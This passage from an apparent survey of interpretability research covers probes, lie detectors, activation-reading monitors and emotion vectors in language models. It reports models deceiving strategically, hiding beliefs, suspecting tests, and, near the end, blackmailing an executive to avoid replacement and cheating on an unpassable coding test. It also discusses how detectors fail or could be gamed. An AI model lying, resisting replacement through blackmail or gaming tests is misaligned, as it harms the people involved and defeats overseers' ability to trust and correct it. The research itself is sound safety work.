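| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 53.1 / 53.2 | 59.4 / 64.1 | 67.3 / 79.9 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 46.2 / 45.9 | 50.0 / 62.9 | 52.4 / 72.1 |

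Zou and colleagues report that LAT outperforms few-shot prompting on all five benchmarks, which is true of the averages over model sizes. However, LAT lost on CommonsenseQA with the 70B model and, very narrowly, on RACE with the 7B model. Its leads with the 7B model on the two ARC sets are only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

LAT's largest average leads are on OpenbookQA and RACE, where few-shot accuracy rose by only 6.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 20.7 on CommonsenseQA. Prompting may have been a poor way to get answers out of these models on the first two benchmarks, leaving more for LAT to recover. On CommonsenseQA, prompting worked well for the 70B model and beat LAT by 3.4 points. The utility results fit this pattern, because asking the model was slightly more accurate than reading the last token until the user pushed for a particular answer.

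The comparison may also favor LAT a little. If the labels used to choose its layer and sign came from the test questions, its accuracy is somewhat inflated. Newer models also follow instructions much better than Llama 2 did, so prompting would probably do better against LAT now.

### Classifiers on activations and monitors that read text

Companies that monitor for misuse have to choose between a probe on the model's activations and a second model that reads the conversation. The probe takes far less compute because the model already produces the activations as it runs. Scoring an activation of 5,000 numbers takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations, while a text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion for each token it reads.

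*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes preliminary tests in which probes on Gemma-3-27B outperformed three general models that read the text (gpt-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini) and two smaller models built for safety checks. Some of this advantage may come from model size rather than from access to activations. By the paper's conservative estimate, gpt-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku have around 8 billion parameters each, while the probes could draw on a 27-billion-parameter model's processing of the conversation. Far stronger text monitors now exist, at a higher price.

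A company can also use both, as in the cascade from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), where a probe checks every conversation and passes uncertain ones to a language model. The combination did better than either method alone at a range of computing budgets. Adding a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model helped even though that model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

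The earlier lie detector caught 90 of the 100 lies in a million messages but wrongly flagged about 10,000 honest ones. If a text monitor with the same error rates rechecks only the flagged messages, and the two make errors independently, 81 lies and about 100 honest messages stay flagged. The text monitor takes more computation to run, but it checks only about 1% of the messages. The first stage's false alarms use computation but don't affect users. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, since both monitors could wrongly flag a joke about robbing a bank.

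According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in 2025 that such a cascade kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone. The paper also cites Youstra and colleagues, who found that probes defend better than language models against attacks written in cipher. This is plausibly because the target model has to decode the request to act on it, so its activations reflect a meaning that a separate model reading the text may miss.

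Probes have drawbacks that these comparisons don't capture. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. It treats monitors becoming outdated after a model update as a separate problem. Updates affect a text monitor less because it doesn't depend on the model's activations.

### Describing activations in words

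Reading vectors and probes measure only concepts that someone has chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe an activation without being told what to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training tries to make the two match, and the measure of success is

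fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the average activation. Always guessing m scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text that still reconstructed activations increasingly well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both parts on summaries written by Claude.

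The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Probably no one would have thought to build a reading vector for this beforehand.

NLAs also invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

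An NLA has no clear advantage for concepts that are obvious from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full input would do well on all their tests with known answers. NLAs also require a lot of computation. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million output tokens, and the main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

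Reading vectors are more interesting for things a model represents but doesn't write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested by describing 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagging the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never voiced the suspicion on 7 of those 10. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. But in a blackmail scenario, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

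To check the NLA's measure of suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model with contrastive vectors, made by subtracting activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt that announced a test. Adding the vectors raised the measure and subtracting them lowered it. Such vectors might therefore detect the suspicion directly, with a tiny fraction of the compute. The researchers agree that linear probes may work too, but they didn't run the comparison.

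### Which method for which case

With few labels, the mean difference is the best activation method to start with, and writing contrasting sentences may remove the need for a labelled dataset. Balasubramanian and Feizi had an AI agent write 25 closely matched sentences per concept and took the mean difference. On ten AxBench concepts, this gave an AUROC of 0.892, or 0.856 against hard negatives alone. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, scored 0.877, but 0.756 on the hard negatives. ReFT-r1 can also train on as few as six examples, and Wu and colleagues found that its performance levels off once it has enough data.

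A trained probe is more attractive when many labels are available, although the 144 examples per concept in AxBench weren't enough for the probe to beat the mean difference.

When the concept is visible in the text, asking a capable language model is usually the simplest option. It needs only a description of the concept, and anyone can check its answer against the passage. A probe on activations becomes worthwhile when there is too much text for that model to read, because the probe can select which passages to send it.

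Reading activations is most useful when the text doesn't mention the concept. Balasubramanian and Feizi studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume a user was male or female without admitting it. A contrastive gender direction identified the assumption with 94% accuracy from activations on the prompt alone, compared with 91% for the oracle and 72% for a sparse autoencoder. The contrastive method had the advantage of subtracting the original model's activations, which an outside auditor might not have. For 20 models that each concealed a secret word, the oracle did best, at 80%, and a search for texts with similar activations reached 73%. The different ranking makes sense because gender had two possible values here and is easy to contrast, while a secret word could be almost anything. An oracle or an NLA can generate guesses about what a model is concealing, and a reading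 vector can then test them on many more texts with little compute.

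## Can honesty and lying be read from activations?

A statement is true if it matches the facts, and a speaker is honest if they say what they believe. Zou and colleagues apply the same distinction to models. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| The model believes | The model says | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
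| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

A model that says Australia's capital is Sydney is lying if it believes the answer is Canberra, but has made an honest mistake if it believes the answer is Sydney. Definitions differ on whether a model is lying if it believes the answer is Sydney but says Canberra. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, count any assertion that the model believes to be false as a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also require the statement to be false, and note that everyday usage typically requires an intent to deceive too. Deception is broader than lying, because a speaker can mislead someone by leaving out a fact.

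Researchers can't directly observe what a model believes, so they rely on the answers it gives when it has no reason to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This makes lies measurable, but it assumes that the model's ordinary answers are sincere, which is what an auditor wants to check when a model might be hiding something.

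### TruthfulQA in 2023

Zou and colleagues used the version of TruthfulQA in which a model has to pick the one correct answer from several choices. They compared three ways of getting an answer from the Llama 2 chat models:

- **Standard scoring** picks the answer that the model considers the most probable text.
- **Asking** has the model rate each answer's truthfulness with one of seven expressions, worth −1 to 1 in equal steps. The score is the average value, weighted by the probability of each expression.
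- **LAT** picks the answer with the highest score along a truthfulness direction.

The LAT direction was extracted from three sources: 50 ARC-Challenge examples, five examples written by the 13B model, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with a true and a false answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
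| Asking | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, ARC-Challenge | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, model-written | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

The three sources gave similar results, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth. For the 7B model, LAT did much better than asking the model, but for the 13B model, asking did slightly better than LAT with the ARC-Challenge examples.

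Zou and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be less honest. Asking becomes much more accurate as models grow, but standard scoring stays at about 30%, which could mean that larger models hold more knowledge that they don't report. A simpler explanation is that standard scoring measures how likely a piece of text is, and people often repeat popular misconceptions, so a model can assign a myth high probability without asserting it. The mismatch also appears without reading activations, since asking the 70B model recovers 29 of the 40 points between standard scoring and the best LAT result.

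As on the utility task, a random opinion from the user reduced accuracy most at the last token. The 7B model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 53.9% to 37.9% at that token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% at "ful", the middle token of "truthfulness".

### The honesty vector and the lie detector

Zou and colleagues used the function template with its two opposite instructions to read honesty. The resulting vector identified the instruction with over 90% accuracy on new examples. All the statements in this data are true, so the accuracy measures detection of the instruction to lie rather than of lying itself.

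The lie detector sums the sign-reversed honesty scores from the middle 20 layers. In one demonstration, a student who got a D− has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and has to report their own grade. The model gave the true grade, but it assigned the letter D a probability of only 39.8%, compared with 37.3% for C. When the user added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the dishonesty score rose. The score also rose while the model explained that a B+ was not "too high that it would raise suspicion".

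Zou and colleagues conclude that the detector responds to activity associated with lying as well as to lies. A monitor built this way might therefore flag a model that is helping with a crime novel or a fraud investigation. They also report that it caught hallucinations, which is useful but means it can flag a model that isn't lying, since a model can make something up without knowing it's false. They give no false-positive rate and leave a full evaluation to later work.

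### Contrast vectors and LoRRA

For control, Zou and colleagues ran each question with the prompts "Give a truthful answer" (x⁺) and "Give an untruthful answer" (x⁻). The contrast vector at layer l is

cₗ = Rₗ(x⁺) − Rₗ(x⁻)

where Rₗ gives the model's activations at that layer. They added a quarter of this vector at every third layer from the 10th onward in the 13B model. A change at one layer alters the activations at all later ones, so they worked from the earliest layer to the latest and recalculated the contrast at each step. This takes more than three times the normal computation whenever the model runs.

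LoRRA moves that cost into training. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 contains about 26 million numbers. With a rank of 8, as in this experiment, B and A together contain about 82,000. Zou and colleagues attached such adapters to some of the attention weights, then trained them to make the activations on an ordinary prompt x match the target

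Rₗ(x) + α[Rₗ(x⁺) − Rₗ(x⁻)] + βv

Every term in the target except v, an optional reading vector, comes from the original model. For honesty, α was 5 and β was 0, so training used only the contrast, without v. The loss was the distance between the adapted model's activations and the target, computed only over response tokens. Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, and the adapters can be merged into the weights afterwards.

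| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition, modified | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The scores are for TruthfulQA with standard scoring. The reading vector and LoRRA used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so the models couldn't have learned the test answers. Telling the model to be more truthful did not improve its score.

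These results show that the interventions made the models more truthful on this benchmark, but Zou and colleagues describe the change as greater honesty. The correct answers in TruthfulQA often contradict a popular belief, so an intervention that made the model more skeptical would also raise the score. A better test of honesty would include questions where the model's belief is wrong, because a more honest model should answer those incorrectly more often.

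### The geometry of truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler and cleaner datasets. They also looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They took a prompt with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations one at a time with those from a prompt about Toronto. The 13B Llama 2 model's answer changed when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the sentence, or at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The activations at the end of the sentence probably summarize the whole statement,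 so Marks and Tegmark looked there for a representation of truth.

Within each dataset, true and false statements separated clearly along the first two principal components, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13B model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. Statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in the 13B model's early layers and in the same direction in later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models and later layers represent truth more abstractly, and that smaller models may instead represent something like close association, as between "Beijing" and "China".

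Negated statements also help rule out likelihood as an explanation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though that makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and likelihood was 0.85 for the statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations, so a direction that works on both can't be tracking likelihood alone.

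Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions. They approximate an activation as

h ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, reverses when the statement contains "not".

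| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is 1 whenever the sentence would be true without its "not". In these examples, t_P therefore tracks whether the city is in the country, much like the association Marks and Tegmark had proposed.

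A mean difference from affirmative statements alone points along t_G + t_P. Along that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is

2(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero and the classifier does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the classifier labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out of the mean difference.

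In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on statements in German. A classifier built on the two directions and trained only on plain factual statements detected lies that models told in more realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy. These results largely answer the objection about negation, but the classifier may still have learned a substitute for truth, because other features could also correlate with truth in the training data.

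*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers one reason a model trained to predict text might represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so recognizing a false statement helps to predict what comes next. The network quickly memorized individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a linear direction. If large models learn truth this way, the direction may partly reflect whether a text comes from a reliable kind of source, rather than what the model believes.

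### From instructed lies to strategic ones

The most important test is whether these readings work on a model that lies without being told to. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used contrasting instructions to train a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, and tested it on scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive. In one, the model acts as a stock trader who uses an insider tip and hides this from a manager.

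Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe reached AUROCs as high as 0.999 and caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. The probe would still be useful at that rate, but it would miss more than a quarter of deceptive replies.

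*Liars' Bench*, released by Kretschmar and colleagues the same year, covers more kinds of lies. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four open models being tested. On most datasets, a probe trained on instruction pairs like those of Zou and colleagues performed close to chance when its cutoff was set to allow 1% false positives on ordinary replies.

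Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several probes on four of the datasets:

- **Convincing game:** The model has to convince the user of something it doesn't believe about itself, such as that it's human.
- **Gender secret:** A fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies it.
- **Harm-pressure choice:** The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question, although it has shown that it knows the right one.
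- **Harm-pressure knowledge report:** The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using activations from a fifth and then two-thirds of the way through the model. The two-direction probe follows the method of Bürger and colleagues, and the last column is for a probe trained on part of the same dataset.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Two directions | Trained on the same dataset |
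|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

Separating truth from negation made almost no difference here. Reading from deeper in the model helped on the convincing game but reversed the ranking on harm-pressure choice, so no single depth suits every kind of lie.

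Moustafa and colleagues also report how many lies each probe caught at its default cutoff, but these figures can mislead because the false-positive rate isn't fixed. For example, logistic regression at the shallower depth caught 96% of the harm-pressure choice lies, but its AUROC was only 0.64, so it must also have flagged at least a third of the honest answers.

### Lies about what a model knows

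Probes did worst on the knowledge reports. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked lies as more honest than honest replies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the replies well but caught no lies at the 1% cutoff, which was chosen on ordinary conversations.

Probes trained on this dataset score highly, but a probe could score well just by detecting denials of knowledge, because nearly all of the lies (125 of Llama's 139) are such denials. Checking whether a reply contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A harder test uses only replies that consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer," which Llama wrote 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly.

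Al Zami and colleagues tried two directions that need no labelled lies. One, a *persona direction*, is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. An existing version with eight deceptive and seven honest characters scored only 0.148 on Llama's knowledge reports. They added characters who deny what they know, characters who are honestly ignorant, and characters who simply give the answer. This improved the score, but mostly because the direction now responded to the words of a denial. At the middle layer, it did no better than random directions on the identical sentences from Llama.

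To compute the *knowledge direction*, Al Zami and colleagues placed the same denials after 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The denials were lies after the first group and honest after the second. The direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. However, a classifier that read only the questions could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question.

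Combining the persona and knowledge directions separated lies from honest replies better than a probe trained on instruction pairs at the same depth. But when the cutoff was set for each dataset to allow false positives on 1% of its honest replies, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Do trained liars know that they are lying?

Researchers often study hidden lies with *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a particular flaw. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it or may just repeat it automatically, and in neither case would it be lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A lie detector that doesn't flag these models' false statements may therefore be correct.

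Cooney's group trained 13 new models that state their hidden beliefs in written reasoning the user doesn't see. One model, for instance, believes that every user is female. It uses the feminine "allée" when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

They tested four detectors: the Goldowsky-Dill probe, a probe trained on the model's response to a question about whether it lied, a classifier based on the probabilities of yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions, and a second model that reads the reasoning. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies. Guessing would score 0.5.

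On instructed lies by the models before this training, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained liars, these scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, with the "did you lie" probe doing best. The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected liars that reveal their beliefs in their reasoning. They couldn't easily avoid selecting liars this way, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief already requires some way of detecting the lie.

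Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable models when the models were told to lie. Cooney and colleagues think that detectors could help as one tool among many in an audit, but that none can yet support a confident claim about what a model believes.

Asking a model to judge its own answer is often competitive with reading its activations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied censored models that give false answers without being told to lie. Having the same model classify its own answer was a strong baseline, though probes took less computation. In a lie-detection competition described by Al Zami and colleagues, the winner of one track that allowed access to activations also used the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript.

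### Flattery, style and instructions

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, and these transferred well between the five but failed on two new tests. In the test of sycophantic lying, Llama 3.3 70B answered a science or mathematics question, then was given it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. Ying's group counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55. Some of these switches may not be lies, though, because an expert's disagreement is a reason to revise an answer.

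The other test used the instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled a *true* statement as the lie because it violated what the user expected. Ordinarily, a model is being honest if it says something true that it believes. But this unusual labelling doesn't explain the AUROC, which was again about 0.55, because a probe that tracked factual truth would have scored close to 0.

Training a model to be an assistant may make its sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. In the 70B model, probes trained on four of the truth types detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it.

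*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether probes depend on the style of the replies, in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data with contrasting instructions, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998. When the replies were written in the style of pirates, Shakespeare or poets, or in other unusual styles, the 27B model's probes did no better than chance. When trained on ordinary data and four of the eight styles, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four.

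This recovery may only show that the probe detects the instruction in more styles. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction. The 4B model's probe scored 0.999 on those examples and 0.998 on the ones where the model gave a false answer.

Luikham compared instructed deception with what he calls spontaneous deception, where a scenario gives the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best AUROC for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918. When a probe trained on instructed data had to distinguish honest replies from fabrications and omissions, it recognized only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions. One likely reason is that a judge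 labelled the spontaneous replies by their content, while the instructed replies were labelled according to their prompts.

Steering showed the opposite pattern. On the spontaneous scenarios, adding the instructed fabrication vector raised the judge's fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous vector raised it to 45.9. The best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). Detecting a behavior and steering it may therefore require different vectors.

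### Is there one honesty direction?

The claim that a single honesty direction exists could mean that some direction separates lies from honest replies in every dataset, that researchers will find it by contrasting prompts, or that the model uses it to generate its replies. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

A single direction can probably detect lying across many datasets. Ying and colleagues trained one linear probe on all their domains together, including both kinds of lying, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. But the test examples came from the same domains as the training data, so this was easier than detecting an unfamiliar kind of lie. Al Zami's group trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. On Llama, the average AUROC was about 0.92 when the knowledge reports were excluded. The persona direction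 did equally well.

Kumar rejects the single-direction hypothesis, partly because a probe using only the first principal component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while one using five components reached at least 0.91. This comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because a linear probe on five components is still a single direction:

a₁(u₁ · h) + … + a₅(u₅ · h) = (a₁u₁ + … + a₅u₅) · h

It does show that honesty isn't the largest source of variation in the activations, which is a problem for methods that rely on PCA. Kumar's transfer results are better evidence. In the 27B model, a probe trained on contrasting instructions scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs.

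That result is also evidence that contrasting prompts do not reliably find a general direction, as are the failures on *Liars' Bench* and the stress tests by von Klinski and colleagues. Luikham's directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Unrelated directions would have a similarity close to 0.01, so the directions clearly overlap, but most of each one is specific to its setting.

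Ying and colleagues propose a spectrum in which some directions work for every kind of truth, some for a few kinds, and some for only one. After removing the best general direction and training again, they found another that worked across domains, and they could repeat this several times. If several such directions are at right angles to each other, there is no particular reason to call any one of them *the* honesty direction.

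There is little evidence that models use the general directions. Steering along a domain-specific direction made Llama more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general one made it slightly worse. A general direction could still be useful for monitoring, because a detector can work without measuring what causes the model to lie. But training a model against such a detector would be risky, since the model might learn to change the detector's reading without changing how it decides what to say.

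A model might also deceive people without any internal state that corresponds to lying. Al Zami and colleagues mention that a model could switch to playing a character who sincerely doesn't know the answer. This would mislead the user, but a detector that looks for a conflict between belief and speech might find none in that character.

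## What do emotion vectors measure?

A high "fear" score also doesn't show whose fear it is, because a language model has to encode the feelings of the people and characters it reads and writes about.

Zou and colleagues studied six emotions in 2023: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to provoke one of the emotions without using words that reveal it. They ran the scenarios through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and plotted each layer's activations in two dimensions. Clusters formed gradually across the layers until each emotion had its own. Mixed emotions, such as happiness with sadness, also formed clusters.

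LAT produced a reading vector for each emotion, and adding one to the model's activations changed the tone of its replies. Shifting the model toward a happier mood also weakened its refusals of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues took these effects as a sign that the model can track its own emotional responses, but a vector for a character's cheerfulness, or just for cheerful prose, could have had the same effects.

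### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues published their much larger study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. For each of the 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant's eviction notice or a neighbor who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. In one "nervous" story, a man keeps wiping his palms on his jeans.

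They fed the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. For an emotion e, the vector at each layer is

vₑ = (average over the stories for e) − (average over all the emotions)

An emotion vector compares an emotion with the average emotion, not with neutral text. About two-thirds of the emotion words belong to groups that the study labels with terms such as fear, despair and hostility. The average is therefore fairly unpleasant, and a score of zero doesn't mean neutral.

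The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on emotionless dialogues, found the principal components that explained half of their variation, and projected those components out of each vector. The main findings were the same without this step, which mostly smoothed fluctuations from token to token.

The list includes "tired", "sleepy" and "worn out", which many people would call bodily states rather than emotions. "Hungry" isn't on it, but the same method could probably produce a vector for hunger. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that getting a vector for "happy" doesn't show that emotions have a special status in the model.

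Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar vectors, and the vector for joy pointed away from the one for sadness. When PCA was applied to the vectors, the first component explained 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. These components resemble two dimensions psychologists often use to describe human emotions, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because a simple model of word meanings might produce a similar structure.

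### Emotion or vocabulary?

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises that possibility about the stories too. It followed the same procedure on new stories, but with fixed word vectors in place of a model's activations. Averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough to identify its emotion, even when the topics were new and the stories could not use the emotion word. Directions computed from whole stories had an AUROC only 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the fixed vectors for the emotion words alone. In one of Claude's "desperate" stories, a man facing arrest has lost his job and his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate" but contains many words that often occur near it.

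In the Tylenol test, only the dose changes, from 500 to 16,000 mg according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rises, the "afraid" score just before the reply goes up and the "calm" score goes down. This is harder to explain with averaged word vectors, because swapping one number for another would change the score by the same amount in a sentence of equal length about steps walked. To respond to the danger, the model has to combine the number with the drug.

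Negation gives similar evidence. In early layers, an emotion word gets a similar score whether the user reports feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the score for the negated version has dropped nearly to zero.

### Four readings of a score

In another version of the dose test, the user feels great, is no longer in pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. The four possible readings of the "terrified" score make different predictions when the dose rises from 1,000 to 8,000 mg.

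| What the score might measure | Prediction for "terrified" at 8,000 mg |
|---|---|
| Emotion words in the text | No change, since the wording is equally cheerful |
| The emotion of a character, here the user | No change, since the user feels great |
| The emotion that fits the next words | A rise just before the reply, which should sound alarmed |
| A lasting state of the model | A rise that continues whatever the model writes next |

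Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference in early layers. In late layers, the score was higher for the dangerous dose, with the largest difference at the last token before the reply. This fits the third reading best. But the score had already risen during the user's message, so the vector may also reflect how dangerous the situation is, regardless of the reply's tone.

In eight other prompts, the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply. In one, the user announced investing all their retirement savings in a cryptocurrency. Scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with scores just before the reply. Scores just before the reply also predicted scores during it better than those at the end of the user's message did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.59.

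The vectors can also track individual characters' emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, then referred back to each person. In later layers, the score for that person's emotion rose again while the score for the other person's stayed low. In dialogues, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant. Adding the vector for "the other speaker is angry" made Claude apologize, and adding the vector for its own anger made it sound angry.

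To look for a lasting emotional state, researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker expresses an emotion, hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues, it identified hidden emotions with 76% accuracy, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

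Vectors computed from speakers who hide an emotion seemed to represent the act of hiding it. When Claude continued a scene about a grieving man, adding the "sad" version of this vector made the man insist that he was fine. A lasting emotional state could still exist in a nonlinear form, or the model could retrieve it from earlier tokens through attention when needed.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex. It learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognizes the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

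No honest solution can pass the coding test. One task asks for a function that adds up a list, with a time limit about five times too short for the largest list. The test lists rise in equal steps, so the model can cheat by checking a few numbers and applying a formula that gives wrong sums for other lists.

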